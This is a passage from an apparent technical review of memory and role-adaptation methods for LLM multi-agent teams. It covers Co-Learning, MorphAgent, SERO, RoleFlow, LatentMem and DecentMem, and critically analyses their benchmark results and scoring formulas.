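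The score favours versions that resemble the final program, even if that program is incorrect, so an error that survives to the end raises the scores of earlier versions that contain it. Qian and colleagues report a threshold of 0.90, which is puzzling because a version's score cannot exceed its similarity to the task, and that similarity averaged only about 0.80 for finished programs in their tests. They may have applied the threshold on a different scale.

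### What the experience pools improved

The researchers compared Co-Learning with ChatDev, MetaGPT and GPT-Engineer, a single agent that writes a whole program in one go.

| System | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality | Seconds per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Engineer | 0.482 | 0.358 | 0.789 | 0.136 | 16 |
| MetaGPT | 0.447 | 0.421 | 0.765 | 0.144 | 154 |
| ChatDev | 0.613 | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.427 | 148 |
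| Co-Learning | 0.950 | 0.965 | 0.797 | 0.730 | 123 |

Co-Learning is essentially ChatDev with experience pools, so the last two rows give the cleanest comparison. The pools raised quality by 71% and cut the average number of exchanges between agents from 4.8 to 3.0. The comparison with MetaGPT deserves less weight, because each group's benchmark favours its own system. On seven tasks that MetaGPT's developers chose, people rated MetaGPT's programs 3.75 out of 4 for executability and ChatDev's 2.25.

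Most of the gain came from completeness, which rose by 55%, while executability rose by 10% and consistency by less than 1%. So the agents mainly learned to stop leaving placeholders, which is useful, but almost any example of finished code might have taught them that. GPT-4 and thirty computer science researchers also preferred Co-Learning's programs in side-by-side comparisons.

The test tasks also closely resembled the training tasks. Both came from the same categories of software, and the similarity between a query and its best match often exceeded 0.85. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a team would perform on a different kind of work.

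Qian and colleagues also tested reduced and altered versions of the memory:

| Version | Records in each pool in use | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Both pools | 537 | 0.730 |
| Assistant's pool only | 537 | 0.684 |
| Instructor's pool only | 537 | 0.531 |
| Neither pool | 0 | 0.427 |
| Single steps instead of shortcuts | 1,604 | 0.640 |
| Only the longest shortcut from each task | 332 | 0.675 |
| Shortcuts without merging identical versions | 605 | 0.682 |

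The assistant's pool alone achieved about 85% of the full gain, so examples of finished code helped much more than examples of good instructions. Recording single steps instead of shortcuts gave the agents about three times as many records but lower quality. This was still much better than no memory, so shortcuts account for only part of the benefit.

The developers added Co-Learning to the released software in January 2024, according to the ChatDev project page. Qian and colleagues still considered such agents better suited to prototypes than to real applications, because the agents tend to write the simplest possible logic when requirements are vague.

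### An example to retrieve or a rule in the role

After the empty-list crash, MetaGPT would add a standing rule to the engineer's prompt, while Co-Learning would store the repaired program for the assistant to retrieve when it receives a similar instruction.

The rule is an exact instruction, but it doesn't include code for the repair. An agent that retrieves the example, the ratings program, gets the repaired code but has to infer which part matters. It might copy the check for an empty list or the layout of the window.

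A bad rule can harm every task, unlike a bad example, which mostly harms tasks that resemble it. An experiment with the original ChatDev suggests how large that effect could be. When Qian and colleagues removed the role descriptions from all the agents' prompts, quality fell from 0.395 to 0.221, the largest drop in their tests. For example, a programmer agent whose role included "prefer GUI design" built programs with windows and buttons, but wrote command-line programs when that line was removed.

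But people wrote those role descriptions, so although the experiment shows that their wording can matter a great deal, it doesn't show whether agents can write good descriptions themselves. Neither group compared rules and examples on the same tasks. Later systems such as Meta-Team and AGORA, which let teams revise their own prompts, provide more direct evidence about rules.

Examples are also easier than rules for a team to remove once they stop helping. A system can count how often agents retrieve each example and delete the ones they never use. A rule is in the prompt every time, so counting its appearances doesn't measure its value. Later rewrites may also merge it with other rules, which makes it harder to take out.

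### What each batch of projects inherits

Co-Learning fills its pools once and never changes them. In *Iterative Experience Refinement of Software-Developing Agents* (May 2024), Dang, Qian and colleagues let the pools change as the team worked. They divided the 1,200 SRDD tasks into six batches with the same mix of categories and collected new shortcuts from each. The first batch ran without examples.

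The researchers tried two ways of passing on experience. In the successive pattern, agents working on a batch can use only the shortcuts from the batch immediately before it. In the cumulative pattern, they can use shortcuts from all earlier batches.

Older lessons can still persist in the successive pattern because agents wrote the third batch's programs using examples from the second. Mistakes can persist too, since a bad example can shape a new program, and the system may then save part of that program as another example.

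| System | Quality | Seconds per program |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDev | 0.467 | 148 |
| Co-Learning | 0.578 | 123 |
| Successive pattern | 0.637 | 179 |
| Cumulative pattern | 0.634 | 182 |

The two patterns differ too little to rank. Quality tended to rise in both over the six batches. The successive pattern reached higher peaks but was less stable, because one poor batch can spoil the whole pool for the next. The cumulative pattern was steadier, but agents retrieved a shrinking share of its records as the pool grew. Age alone did not make a record useless, since agents kept using records from all the earlier batches about equally.

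Scores from the two papers are not comparable. Co-Learning scored 0.730 in its own paper but 0.578 in the paper by Dang and colleagues, although both experiments used SRDD and GPT-3.5. The difference is more than twice the 0.06 gain that Dang and colleagues report over Co-Learning.

To keep the store from growing without limit, the researchers added two rules for removing weak entries. The system keeps shortcuts from the latest batch, which no agent has had a chance to use, only if their gain in score is large enough. Once shortcuts have been available for a batch, the system ranks them by how often agents retrieved them and keeps the top ones that together account for up to 95% of retrievals. If five shortcuts account for 60, 25, 10, 4 and 1 of 100 retrievals, it keeps the first three.

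These rules reduced the store from 8,053 records to 930, about 11.5% of its original size, and quality stayed about the same or improved, so most of the records were evidently unnecessary for these tasks. But the second rule measures how often a record is used rather than whether it helps, so a flawed example that matches many requests would stay. Later experiments on the spread of errors tested deletion rules in isolation.

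### Cross-task learning beyond software

The group extended this approach to other kinds of task with MAEL, described in *Cross-Task Experiential Learning on LLM-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025). MAEL replaced the instructor and assistant with a network of four agents, each with its own experience pool. An agent can solve a task itself, or split it among its neighbours and then criticise and combine their answers.

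MAEL also stores different information in the pools: the input and output of each important decision, with a reward, instead of extracted shortcuts. The reward for a solution is its measured quality. The reward for splitting a task is the average reward of the parts, and the reward for a critique depends on how much the solution improved afterwards.

Weak records can stay in the pool, because the system takes quality into account at retrieval:

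$$\text{retrieval score} = 0.5 \times \text{similarity} + 0.5 \times \text{reward}$$

Suppose one record has a similarity of 0.9 and a reward of 0.3, and another has a similarity of 0.7 and a reward of 0.8. They score 0.60 and 0.75, so the agent gets the less similar but more successful example. Smallville's retrieval formula also combined similarity with a second score for each record, but that score was only the model's estimate of how important the event was.

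The researchers collected experience from 30 training tasks per benchmark, then tried two ways of using the pools. In one, the agents retrieve a single past task and follow it throughout. In the other, they search again at every decision. The table gives the scores with GPT-3.5 as the backbone model.

| Benchmark | Type of task | No examples | One past task throughout | New search at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
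| SRDD | Whole programs | 67.17 | 71.93 | 76.43 |
| HumanEval | Single Python functions | 76.67 | 90.00 | 86.67 |
| CommonGen-Hard | Sentences that use given concepts | 34.50 | 46.54 | 42.81 |
| MMLU | Questions on 57 subjects | 80.00 | 80.00 | 76.67 |
| GSM-8K | School mathematics problems | 70.00 | 60.00 | 50.00 |

Experience helped most where tasks had parts in common, such as the user accounts needed by both an expense tracker and a library lending system. In one case, agents building a simulation of football shots had written the necessary classes, but the main function was still a placeholder. The retrieved example showed an earlier agent connecting a new class to its main function. The agent did the same, and completeness rose from 0 to 1 in a single round. Most of Co-Learning's gain came from this kind of improvement.

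Some of the benefit may come from seeing any worked example. When Li and colleagues deliberately retrieved dissimilar records with low rewards, the team solved 80.0% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 73.3% without examples in the same experiment and 90.0% with similar, high-reward records.

On GSM-8K, examples lowered the team's score, and searching at every step lowered it most. Li and colleagues suggest that solutions to these problems have little in common, so the examples distract the model and lengthen its prompt. The tests on HumanEval, MMLU and GSM-8K probably used only 30 questions each, since all the scores are multiples of one thirtieth. If so, the best gain on HumanEval was four problems and the worst loss on GSM-8K was six.

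## MorphAgent: agents that rewrite their own profiles

MetaGPT's developers proposed that agents edit the constraints in their role prompts between projects, but reported no experiment. In *MorphAgent* (October 2024), Lu, Shao and colleagues described and tested a team whose agents rewrite their entire role prompts, called profiles. A profile covers the agent's skills, its adjustments to the current task and its rules for working with others.

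### From identical profiles to different roles

In most of the experiments, three agents run on the same backbone model. They start with identical or nearly identical profiles, and no manager assigns roles. One agent's starting profile, as printed in the paper, is just "collaborative agent with unique perspective".

Before the team begins a task, a program gives the profiles three scores, for clarity, differentiation and alignment with the task. Each agent then receives feedback and writes a new profile. The feedback depends on what happened to the scores:

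| Situation | Feedback to the agent |
|---|---|
| First evaluation | Names the weak points, such as a lack of clarity |
| Scores rose | Praises the new profile and encourages further refinement |
| Scores fell | Warns that the profile has got worse and suggests revisiting recent changes |
| Profiles look alike | Lists the similar profiles and asks the agent to consider other roles |

The agent rewrites its profile for up to five rounds, stopping early if all three scores have improved by more than 0.1. An edit stands even if it lowers the scores. The program shows the agent its old and new profiles with their scores, and the agent decides what to write next.

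The agents then work on the task in rounds. In each round, an agent looks at the others' progress and chooses to act or skip. If it acts, it also comments on its own work and its teammates'. The action, its result and these comments go into the prompt for another profile update, which takes only one round. The task ends when every agent skips or the team reaches its round limit.

In a software example, all three agents began by writing code and duplicated each other's work. By the second round of profile updates, one had started to concentrate on communication. By the fifth, the team had separate roles for coordination, development and debugging.

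### Scoring the wording of a role

The role clarity score (RCS) of an agent $a$ with profile $p$ combines three measurements of the text:

$$\text{RCS}(a) = \beta_1 \, \text{DEP}(p) + \beta_2 \, \text{ENT}(p) + \beta_3 \, \text{SKILL}(p), \qquad \beta_1 + \beta_2 + \beta_3 = 1$$

DEP measures grammatical complexity as the average number of words that depend on each subject, object or similar part of a sentence. ENT is the entropy of the word frequencies, which is higher when the vocabulary is varied. SKILL combines the words' average similarity to terms such as "skill" and "expertise" with the share of words that look like names of skills. A long, varied sentence about expertise can therefore score higher than a short instruction such as "try an empty list", even though the instruction tells a tester exactly what to do.

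The task-role alignment score (TRAS) compares the profiles with the description of task $T$:

$$\text{TRAS} = \alpha \, S_{\text{sim}} + (1-\alpha) \, S_{\text{cap}}, \qquad S_{\text{cap}} = 1 - \lvert C_T - \bar{C}_A \rvert$$

$S_{\text{sim}}$ is the average cosine similarity between the task and the $n$ profiles. $S_{\text{cap}}$ is high when the difficulty of the task, $C_T$, matches the average capability of the agents, $\bar{C}_A$. The program also estimates both of these from wording. For the agent with profile $p_i$, the capability is:

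$$C_A(p_i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos(v_{p_i}, v_{\text{capable}}) - \cos(v_{p_i}, v_{\text{limited}})\right)$$

Here $v_{p_i}$ is the embedding of the profile, $v_{\text{capable}}$ is the average embedding of words such as "expert", "senior" and "certified", and $v_{\text{limited}}$ is the average for words such as "beginner" and "novice". $C_T$ uses the same formula with words such as "complex" and "basic". If a task has a difficulty of 0.65 and the team has an average capability of 0.55, $S_{\text{cap}}$ is 0.90. If the agents then add the word "expert" to their profiles and the average rises to 0.62, $S_{\text{cap}}$ rises to 0.97 even though the agents' actual abilities have not changed.

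### How different the profiles became

The role differentiation score (RDS) is based on the average dissimilarity between pairs of profiles:

$$\text{RDS} = h\left(\frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \cos(e(p_i), e(p_j))\right)\right)$$

Here $e(p_i)$ is the embedding of profile $i$, and $h$ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take three profiles with these invented similarities:

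| Pair | Cosine similarity | Dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| Coder and tester | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Coder and coordinator | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Tester and coordinator | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The average dissimilarity is 0.30, which the plain sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, converts to a score of about 0.57. Three identical profiles would have an average dissimilarity of 0 and a score of 0.5, the lowest possible with the plain sigmoid.

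In an example with a question about medical negligence, the differentiation score rose from 0.0068 to 0.5051 over four rewrites. Lu and colleagues must have shifted or stretched the sigmoid, because a plain one could not have produced the earlier scores, which were all below 0.5. Under a plain sigmoid, 0.5051 would mean an average dissimilarity of about 0.02, so the profiles would still be nearly identical. The paper's appendix doesn't give the scaling, so the scores show that the profiles moved apart, but not how far.

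The same value, 0.5051, also appears for the software example, which involved a different task. That may be a coincidence or a copying error.

In the negligence example, the agent's clarity rose from 0.42 to 0.68 when it first named a subject, evaluating causation in complex scenarios. Three more rewrites expanded this into a long paragraph about ethical dilemmas, systemic factors and patient safety, but raised clarity only to 0.73.

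### Small gains on coding problems

To find out whether the scores help, Lu and colleagues tested versions of the team on BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems:

| Scores in use | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.67% | 38.33% |
| Clarity only | 50.00% | 39.33% |
| Differentiation only | 41.66% | 37.00% |
| Alignment only | 49.66% | 35.33% |
| All three | 52.00% | 43.33% |

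With GPT-4o-mini, differentiation alone lowered the team's score by nine percentage points, plausibly because it rewards agents for being different even when the task doesn't need different workers. For example, a team writing one short function may have little use for a third speciality.

All three scores together gained 5 points with GPT-3.5-Turbo but only 1.33 with GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model. The percentages are all consistent with 300 answers per version. If that was the number, the gain was fifteen answers with GPT-3.5-Turbo and four with GPT-4o-mini, and a gain of four could easily be due to chance.

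One explanation for the difference is that a stronger model can already work out what a task requires, so a better description of its role adds little. If so, the benefit could be even smaller with the far stronger models of late 2026. But results from two models on one benchmark aren't enough to establish a trend, and specialised roles may be more useful in longer projects than in single programming problems.

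A separate experiment compared the full system with a "naive" version, in which agents could choose to update their profiles but received no scores. Each team worked through sequences of six problems, starting with three from BigCodeBench and then switching to three of another kind. GPTSwarm, a system that connects agents in a graph, kept the same structure throughout. These are the results after the switch, with GPT-4o-mini:

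| System | General reasoning | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPTSwarm | 48.67% | 11.33% |
| Naive profile updates | 67.33% | 58.00% |
| MorphAgent | 68.67% | 63.33% |

The naive version already had most of MorphAgent's advantage over GPTSwarm. Using the scores added about one point in reasoning and five in mathematics. Even the five-point gain is hard to attribute to better adaptation, because MorphAgent was also four points ahead on the coding problems before the switch to mathematics.

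Larger teams didn't help either. On the mathematics benchmark, accuracy was 66.67% with three agents, 66.19% with five and 65.71% with ten.

### When agents stop responding

Lu and colleagues also tested what happens when agents fail. In each round, every agent had a fixed probability of not responding. When that probability was 80%, MorphAgent still scored between 40% and 54% across coding, reasoning and mathematics. The three comparison systems, GPTSwarm, AgentVerse and AFLOW, scored between 1% and 20%.

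This is the largest advantage in the paper, but the profiles may contribute little to it. In a team of three, all the agents fail in the same round about 51% of the time (0.8³). If any one agent can answer the question and the team has three rounds, the chance that at least one responds is about 87%. In a fixed sequence where three agents must each respond once, the chance of finishing is 0.8% (0.2³). Interchangeable agents and repeated rounds could produce much of this resilience without any rewriting. The researchers report no failure test with rewriting switched off, which would show how much the rewriting adds.

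### Good descriptions and good workers

MorphAgent scores profiles on the assumption that a team with better-worded profiles will do better work. Lu and colleagues checked the scores on five teams with handwritten profiles, and the results show how poorly wording can reflect ability.

One deliberately vague team consisted of a "person who works with money", a "team player with good communication skills" and an "experienced professional in the field". It correctly ranked lowest on clarity, but its differentiation score was 0.71, higher than the 0.68 of a team with a graphic designer, a content strategist and a video editor. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that differentiation can mislead on its own.

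The alignment score has a similar weakness. For the task of developing a mobile stock-trading app, a finance team (an investment analyst, a risk specialist and a blockchain developer) scored 0.54, and a technology team (a full-stack developer, an AI researcher and a cloud systems engineer) scored 0.38. The finance team evidently scored higher because its profiles shared the task's subject, even though the technology team had more of the skills needed to build an app.

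Role prompts can still matter. *Morphogenetic Harness* matched skill-specific prompts to questions and found no significant overall gain over a generic prompt to reason step by step. But giving a model the wrong skill prompt cut its accuracy in mathematics by 40 percentage points. A bad role can evidently hurt performance more than a good one helps, so it is risky to let agents rewrite roles without checking the changes.

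A profile may also help more when it supplies information that the task leaves out. For example, ChatDev's programmer built programs with windows and buttons because its role prompt required them. The profile in the negligence example, by contrast, mostly restated the subject of the question in grander terms.

Several other systems rely less on an agent's description of itself and give the decision to a separate critic, a gate with fixed rules, a trained router or, in Meta-Team and AGORA, the whole team.

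### A separate critic

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried a centralised approach in *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams*, several months before MorphAgent. Their agents did housework together in a simulated home. Their method, Criticize-Reflect, revised an organisational prompt instead of individual profiles. This prompt is a shared text describing who leads and how the team communicates.

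After each attempt at a task, one language model, the critic, reads the full record of messages and actions. It identifies the steps that mattered most, assesses each agent and ranks them as leaders. A second model, the coordinator, uses this analysis, the time taken and the amount of communication to write a new organisational prompt for the next attempt. The first prompt made Agent 1 the leader. Later prompts introduced chains of command, two leaders or a change of leader during the task.

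The evidence is the team's completion time, which is harder to improve by wording alone. With three GPT-3.5 agents, the best new prompt made the team significantly faster (p < 0.05), though the reported statistic reaches that threshold only in a one-sided test. The results were weaker for three GPT-4 agents (p = 0.06) and for a mixed team (p = 0.38).

When Guo and colleagues removed the critic, performance fell. The coordinator then had to process the whole record itself, and it wrote a prompt with vague advice about flexible networks and rotating leadership. The team worked more slowly with this prompt, though it might sound like good management.

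The researchers also tried the best prompt from one task, preparing afternoon tea, on six others. It outperformed a fixed GPT-4 leader on the three harder tasks and made little difference on the three easier ones. This is evidence that a revised organisation can carry over to new work, although all the tasks were set in the same simulated home.

### Edits with fixed rules and a score

SERO, the system in *Roles with Rails*, keeps a permanent pool of roles and tests every change to it. Each role is a card with a prompt and separate fields for its skills, its type, how it communicates and whether the system may delete it. A program can check these fields without interpreting the prompt.

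An edit must respect five rules, which the researchers call contracts:

- **Capability:** the pool still covers every required skill.
- **Communication:** the chosen agents can still pass messages to one another in a workable order.
- **Validation:** a role that checks answers remains available when the system needs one.
- **Aggregation:** one protected role still makes the final decision.
- **Output:** the answer still has the required format.

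For each training task, the team first answers with its current pool. A small neural network, the controller, then proposes adding a role, removing one or making no change. If it chooses to add one, a language model writes the new card. The team answers the same task again with the edited pool, and the system calculates the difference:

$$R_t = \text{score with the edited pool} - \text{score with the current pool}$$

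In the main phase of training, SERO keeps the edit only if $R_t$ is above zero. Otherwise it restores the old pool. If an edit removed the tester's role from the software team and the empty-list crash returned, the score would fall and SERO would restore the role.

This is stricter than MorphAgent's advice, but the system judges each edit on the same task that prompted it, not on a held-out one. An edit that helps with only one question, or a lucky second answer, can therefore change the permanent pool. SERO also goes through its 20 to 40 training tasks ten times, so there are many opportunities for lucky results. The final tests did use hundreds of separate tasks.

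The system also estimates how useful each role is. From time to time it runs a task with and without a role and records the difference in score as $\hat{\phi}_i$. It then updates the role's long-term credit:

$$\bar{c}_i \leftarrow (1-\mu)\,\bar{c}_i + \mu\,\hat{\phi}_i$$

With $\mu = 0.1$, a role with a credit of 0.40 that turns a wrong answer into a right one ($\hat{\phi}_i = 1$) rises to 0.46. SERO uses this credit, together with each role's similarity to the task, to choose the team. An ablation shows how much the parts contribute:

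| Version | OlympiadBench (mathematics and physics) | TableBench (questions about tables) | NaturalPlan (fully correct plans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SERO | 65.37 | 64.95 | 57.33 |
| No changes to roles | 65.07 | 63.44 | 56.22 |
| No protected roles | 64.35 | 63.32 | 56.11 |
| No credit | 63.67 | 63.58 | 44.11 |
| Random edits, no score test | 50.87 | 61.31 | 44.67 |

Changing the roles added only 0.3 to 1.5 points. Credit mattered far more on NaturalPlan, where removing it lowered performance by 13 points. The pool of roles for that benchmark also stayed almost unchanged during training with two of the three backbone models. So the system gained mainly by learning which existing roles to use, much as MAEL gained by retrieving records that had worked before.

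The ablation used only one run, and results on OlympiadBench varied widely between runs, so it is only weak evidence that randomly editing roles without a test is harmful. In the main experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a team with frozen roles and no learned credit averaged 52.97 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 10.68. Random edits averaged slightly higher, at 55.97. The more reliable finding is that full SERO was better and steadier, averaging 65.15 and varying by only about one point.

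Averaged over the benchmarks, SERO beat the strongest alternative by 5.5 points with Gemini and 1.5 points with GPT-4o-mini, but with the smaller Qwen3-8B it finished 0.7 points behind a hand-designed team.

### Adding a role during the task

SERO changes its roles during training and then freezes them, whereas *RoleFlow* changes the team while the team works on a question. RoleFlow's router is a language model with 7 billion weights. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding decisions that led to better answers. The agents run on GPT-4o-mini, whose weights stay fixed.

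The router first arranges a few roles in a chain. If a validator rejects the chain's answer and reports what is wrong, the router makes one change and the chain runs again, up to three times. The router can request a role that doesn't exist yet, and GPT-4o-mini then writes its prompt. For example, if an answer confused two people with similar names, the router could add a fact checker.

During training, the system runs the chain both with and without each proposed change, starting from the same state:

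$$A = R(\text{with the edit}) - R(\text{without the edit})$$

The reward $R$ depends on whether an answer passes the validator and on its score. If the chain earns 1.4 with the fact checker and 0.5 without it, the edit receives a credit of 0.9. Training applies this credit only to the part of the router's output that named the edit, so a bad decision made later doesn't reduce the credit for a good one. In normal use, the system skips this comparison and runs the edited chain.

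Most of the benefit appeared on questions that require several facts. The scores below are F1, which measures word overlap between the answer and the reference answer.

| Version | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 45.6 | 24.5 | 23.4 |
| Full RoleFlow | 55.6 | 43.5 | 42.1 |
| Same chain for every question | 45.7 | 29.6 | 25.0 |
| No new roles | 45.3 | 30.6 | 16.3 |
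| At most one edit | 51.8 | 36.4 | 33.6 |
| Training without credit for single edits | 53.5 | 41.0 | 39.5 |

The ability to add roles was essential, while the special training method contributed only two or three points and made almost no difference on coding problems.

In a further test that bears directly on MorphAgent's assumption, the researchers kept the names and positions of the new roles but replaced each tailored prompt with "You are a helpful assistant supporting the reasoning chain". On HotpotQA, the score fell from 55.6 to 50.5, still well above the 45.3 without new roles. Across the three benchmarks, the generic prompts kept between half and three-quarters of the benefit. Much of the gain therefore came from adding a step at the right point, and the rest came from the tailored prompts.

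RoleFlow starts each new task with its original four roles, even though its library for these questions grew to about 48 during training. Only the router's learned skill at changing the team carries over between tasks, and that skill depends on a validator that can recognise a bad answer and explain what is wrong with it.

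## LatentMem, DecentMem and other designs: one memory for the team or one for each agent

Agents with different roles may also need different memories. A tester has little use for the coder's notes on file formats, but both could use the record of the averaging function's crash. LatentMem keeps one bank of records for the whole team and adapts the records it retrieves to each agent's role. DecentMem gives every agent its own records, which no other agent can search.

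### What a team gains by sharing

A shared store fills up faster than private ones. If a coder, a tester and a reviewer each save one record per task, each private store holds 50 records after 50 tasks, while a shared one holds 150. An agent that joins later can use all 150 immediately, whereas its own private store would be empty.

Sharing can also make handoffs smoother. A tester that can read what the coder has already tried won't suggest the same fix again. *AIM* (2026) proposes a memory for several agents and users. It cites an earlier system, INMS, in which a common pool improved question answering across agents.

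*G-Memory* (2025) is a shared store that arranges a team's history in three layers. The lowest layer records who said what during each task. The middle layer holds the tasks, each marked as failed or resolved and linked to its conversation. The top layer holds general insights, connected to one another through the tasks. G-Memory is the main shared store that later designs use for comparison.

### What sharing can cost

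More records also mean more clutter, and a similarity score can't tell whose notes suit the coder's job.

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists four other ways a shared store can fail. Suppose the coder saves "this library crashes on empty lists", and the tester later saves a note that an update has fixed the problem. If the store keeps both notes, it contains a contradiction. If agents keep retrieving the old one, stale information spreads. If the store no longer shows who wrote each note and why, nobody can work out which is right. The fourth failure is leakage, where an agent reads data it isn't allowed to see, such as another customer's.

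Some systems address these problems. According to *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), every entry in Collaborative Memory carries a permanent note of its source agent, the resources that agent used and the time. AIM uses a language model to decide which records are private, so that users don't have to label them. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for access to shared memory, compares plain retrieval with retrieval that also depends on who is asking and what they may see. But AIM's survey of earlier work found no benchmark that tests whether a memory stays intact when several agents update it at once, so the worry about conflicting writes still rests mostly on argument and isolated examples.

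Hao, Long and Zhao (2026) object to shared memory in *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Systems via Decentralized Memory*, arguing that agents that retrieve from the same pool will drift towards a single strategy, however distinct their roles were at the start. If the coder and the tester both read "check for empty lists", the tester may try an empty list, see it pass and never try a list of blanks, which the coder also overlooked. This is plausible, but Hao and colleagues infer it from task scores and report no measurement of how similar the agents' behaviour became.

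### LatentMem: a common bank, read differently by each role

Fu, Xue and colleagues (2026) also worry about agents becoming alike, but in *LatentMem* they keep the common store and change how agents read it. Their experience bank holds raw trajectories, with no summaries or extracted lessons. Each step records which agent acted, what prompt it received and what it produced. When a new task arrives, the system retrieves the trajectory with the highest cosine similarity to it.

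A second language model, the composer, then reads that trajectory together with the role prompt of the agent whose turn it is. It produces a small block of numbers instead of text:

$$m = C_\phi(\text{role prompt}, \text{retrieved trajectory})$$

Here $C_\phi$ is the composer, $\phi$ stands for its trainable weights, and $m$ is the memory that the agent receives. The memory consists of eight vectors, each the same length as the backbone model's internal vectors. After the backbone model converts the agent's prompt into vectors, the system appends these eight to them. They take up the space of eight tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), however long the trajectory was. The coder and the tester can start from the same record of the crash and receive different memories of it.

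The composer has to learn which numbers help. For each training question, the team makes a group of attempts, and the system compares each attempt's reward $R$ with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R(\hat{\tau}_i) - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If one of four attempts is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then adjusts the composer to make the words in the correct attempt more likely and those in the failures less likely. The backbone model's weights stay fixed, although the learning signal passes through the model to reach the composer.

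### How much of LatentMem's gain comes from tailoring

Fu and colleagues filled the bank with 40,580 trajectories from four training sets: two of trivia, one of yes-or-no reasoning and one of programming. They tested on those four tasks and on two others, BigCodeBench and PDDL, a set of planning games. The table gives average scores over all six with Qwen3-4B, a small model, in four existing team structures. They had trained the composer with only the first two structures.

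| Team structure | No memory | Best text memory | LatentMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 53.61 | 56.09 | 62.75 |
| MacNet | 50.73 | 57.21 | 60.02 |
| CAMEL | 53.22 | 55.27 | 61.12 |
| DyLAN | 51.51 | 56.80 | 60.72 |

The best text memory was G-Memory in the first three rows and JoyAgent, which keeps layers of lessons and procedures, in the last row. LatentMem's lead is consistent, and it held for team structures the composer had never seen. Among unfamiliar tasks, LatentMem's gain over no memory was 4 to 7 points on the planning games but only 2 to 3 on BigCodeBench.

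The paper's headline gain of 19.36 points comes from trivia questions in DyLAN, where the best older memory system gained 18.68, so LatentMem's advantage there was only 0.68 points.

A harder problem is that LatentMem is trained and the text memories aren't. To check this, Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned the agents' own backbone model with a method called MARTI, using the same computing budget. They also ran LatentMem without role prompts, so every agent received the same memory. The table shows the scores on KodCode, the programming set. The fourth row is the full scores minus the reported losses of 2.30 and 6.45 points.

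| Version | AutoGen | MacNet |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 68.40 | 70.40 |
| G-Memory | 71.40 | 72.50 |
| Fine-tuned agents (MARTI) | 74.20 | 73.10 |
| LatentMem, same memory for all | 74.50 | 72.45 |
| LatentMem | 76.80 | 78.90 |

Fine-tuning alone beat G-Memory in both columns, so comparing LatentMem with text memories partly measures the value of training. The last two rows give the more useful comparison. Identical memories kept almost three-quarters of the gain in AutoGen, which has two agents here, but only about a quarter in MacNet, which has five. Tailoring evidently matters more when a team has more roles. But if the researchers removed the role prompts from a composer trained with them, without retraining it, some of the loss may come from the missing input.

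In both rows, every agent draws on the same memory bank, so LatentMem is evidence for having agents read a shared bank differently, but not for splitting it up.

Another ablation stopped the memory bank from growing during the test, which lowered the score by 3.60 points on KodCode and by 7.63 on the planning games. The second loss is larger than LatentMem's entire gain on those games with Qwen3-4B in any team structure. A bank filled only with trivia and programs apparently did not help with planning, and may have hurt it, until the team began to add planning tasks of its own.

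LatentMem uses few tokens. On KodCode with AutoGen, it used about 10,000 fewer than the team without memory, while JoyAgent used 1.87 million more. LatentMem also handles larger retrievals better than G-Memory. When the number of retrieved trajectories rose from three to five, G-Memory's accuracy on KodCode fell from 72.95% to 70.25%, while LatentMem's kept rising.

These savings don't account for training the composer. The method also requires access to the backbone model's internals, which companies that sell models over the internet don't usually give. Nobody can read the eight vectors, so if the composer turned the record of the crash into bad advice for the tester, a developer could inspect the original trajectory but not the advice.

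### DecentMem: private pools and a choice between old and new

In DecentMem, a system by Hao and colleagues, each agent has its own two memory pools. The exploitation pool holds records of past work: the situation, what the agent did, how the work passed to other agents, and the agent's comment on why it chose that action. The exploration pool holds new candidates that the agent generates for the current task without looking at past records.

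At each stage of a task, a router picks one of the pools at random. The chance of picking the exploitation pool depends on its weight $w$, while the exploration pool's weight is always 1:

$$\alpha = \frac{w}{w + 1}$$

With $w = 1.5$, the agent consults its past work 60% of the time. If no past record is similar enough to the task, it explores instead.

Another language model scores each stage from 0 to 10. If the agent used old records and the score rose from the previous stage, $w$ goes up by 0.5, so 1.5 becomes 2 and the chance of using old records again rises to 67%. If the score didn't rise, the system halves $w$ but keeps it at 1 or above, so 1.5 becomes 1 and the chance drops to 50%. After a stage of exploration the rule is reversed, so a success makes the agent rely less on its past.

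The rule counts a stage as a success only if its score is higher than the previous stage's. Oddly, it treats an agent that uses old records and scores 9 at every stage the same as one that keeps scoring 2.

When the task ends, everything in the exploration pool moves to the exploitation pool, whether or not it worked. The judge's score changes how often the agent consults its past records but doesn't keep bad ones out, a weakness that matters for how errors spread.

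Hao and colleagues also prove that an agent can never get permanently stuck in one kind of solution, because it always has some chance of exploring and a language model could in principle propose anything. They further prove that regret, the total reward lost compared with always using the best mixture of the two pools, grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions. The average loss per decision therefore shrinks towards zero.

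The second proof applies to an idealised version of DecentMem, in which the router's adjustments get smaller over time. In the actual system they don't shrink. At $w = 4$, one failure cuts the chance of using old records from 80% to 67%, whether it happens on the first task or the thousandth. Neither theorem depends on the pools being private, so neither shows that private memory is better than shared memory.

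### What DecentMem's results can attribute to privacy

The researchers tested DecentMem on competition mathematics (AIME), Python problems, simulated households and BBH, a mixed set of reasoning questions. They used five small open models and three team structures. The table shows averages over the four benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, except for the last column, which shows the reduction in tokens on BBH alone.

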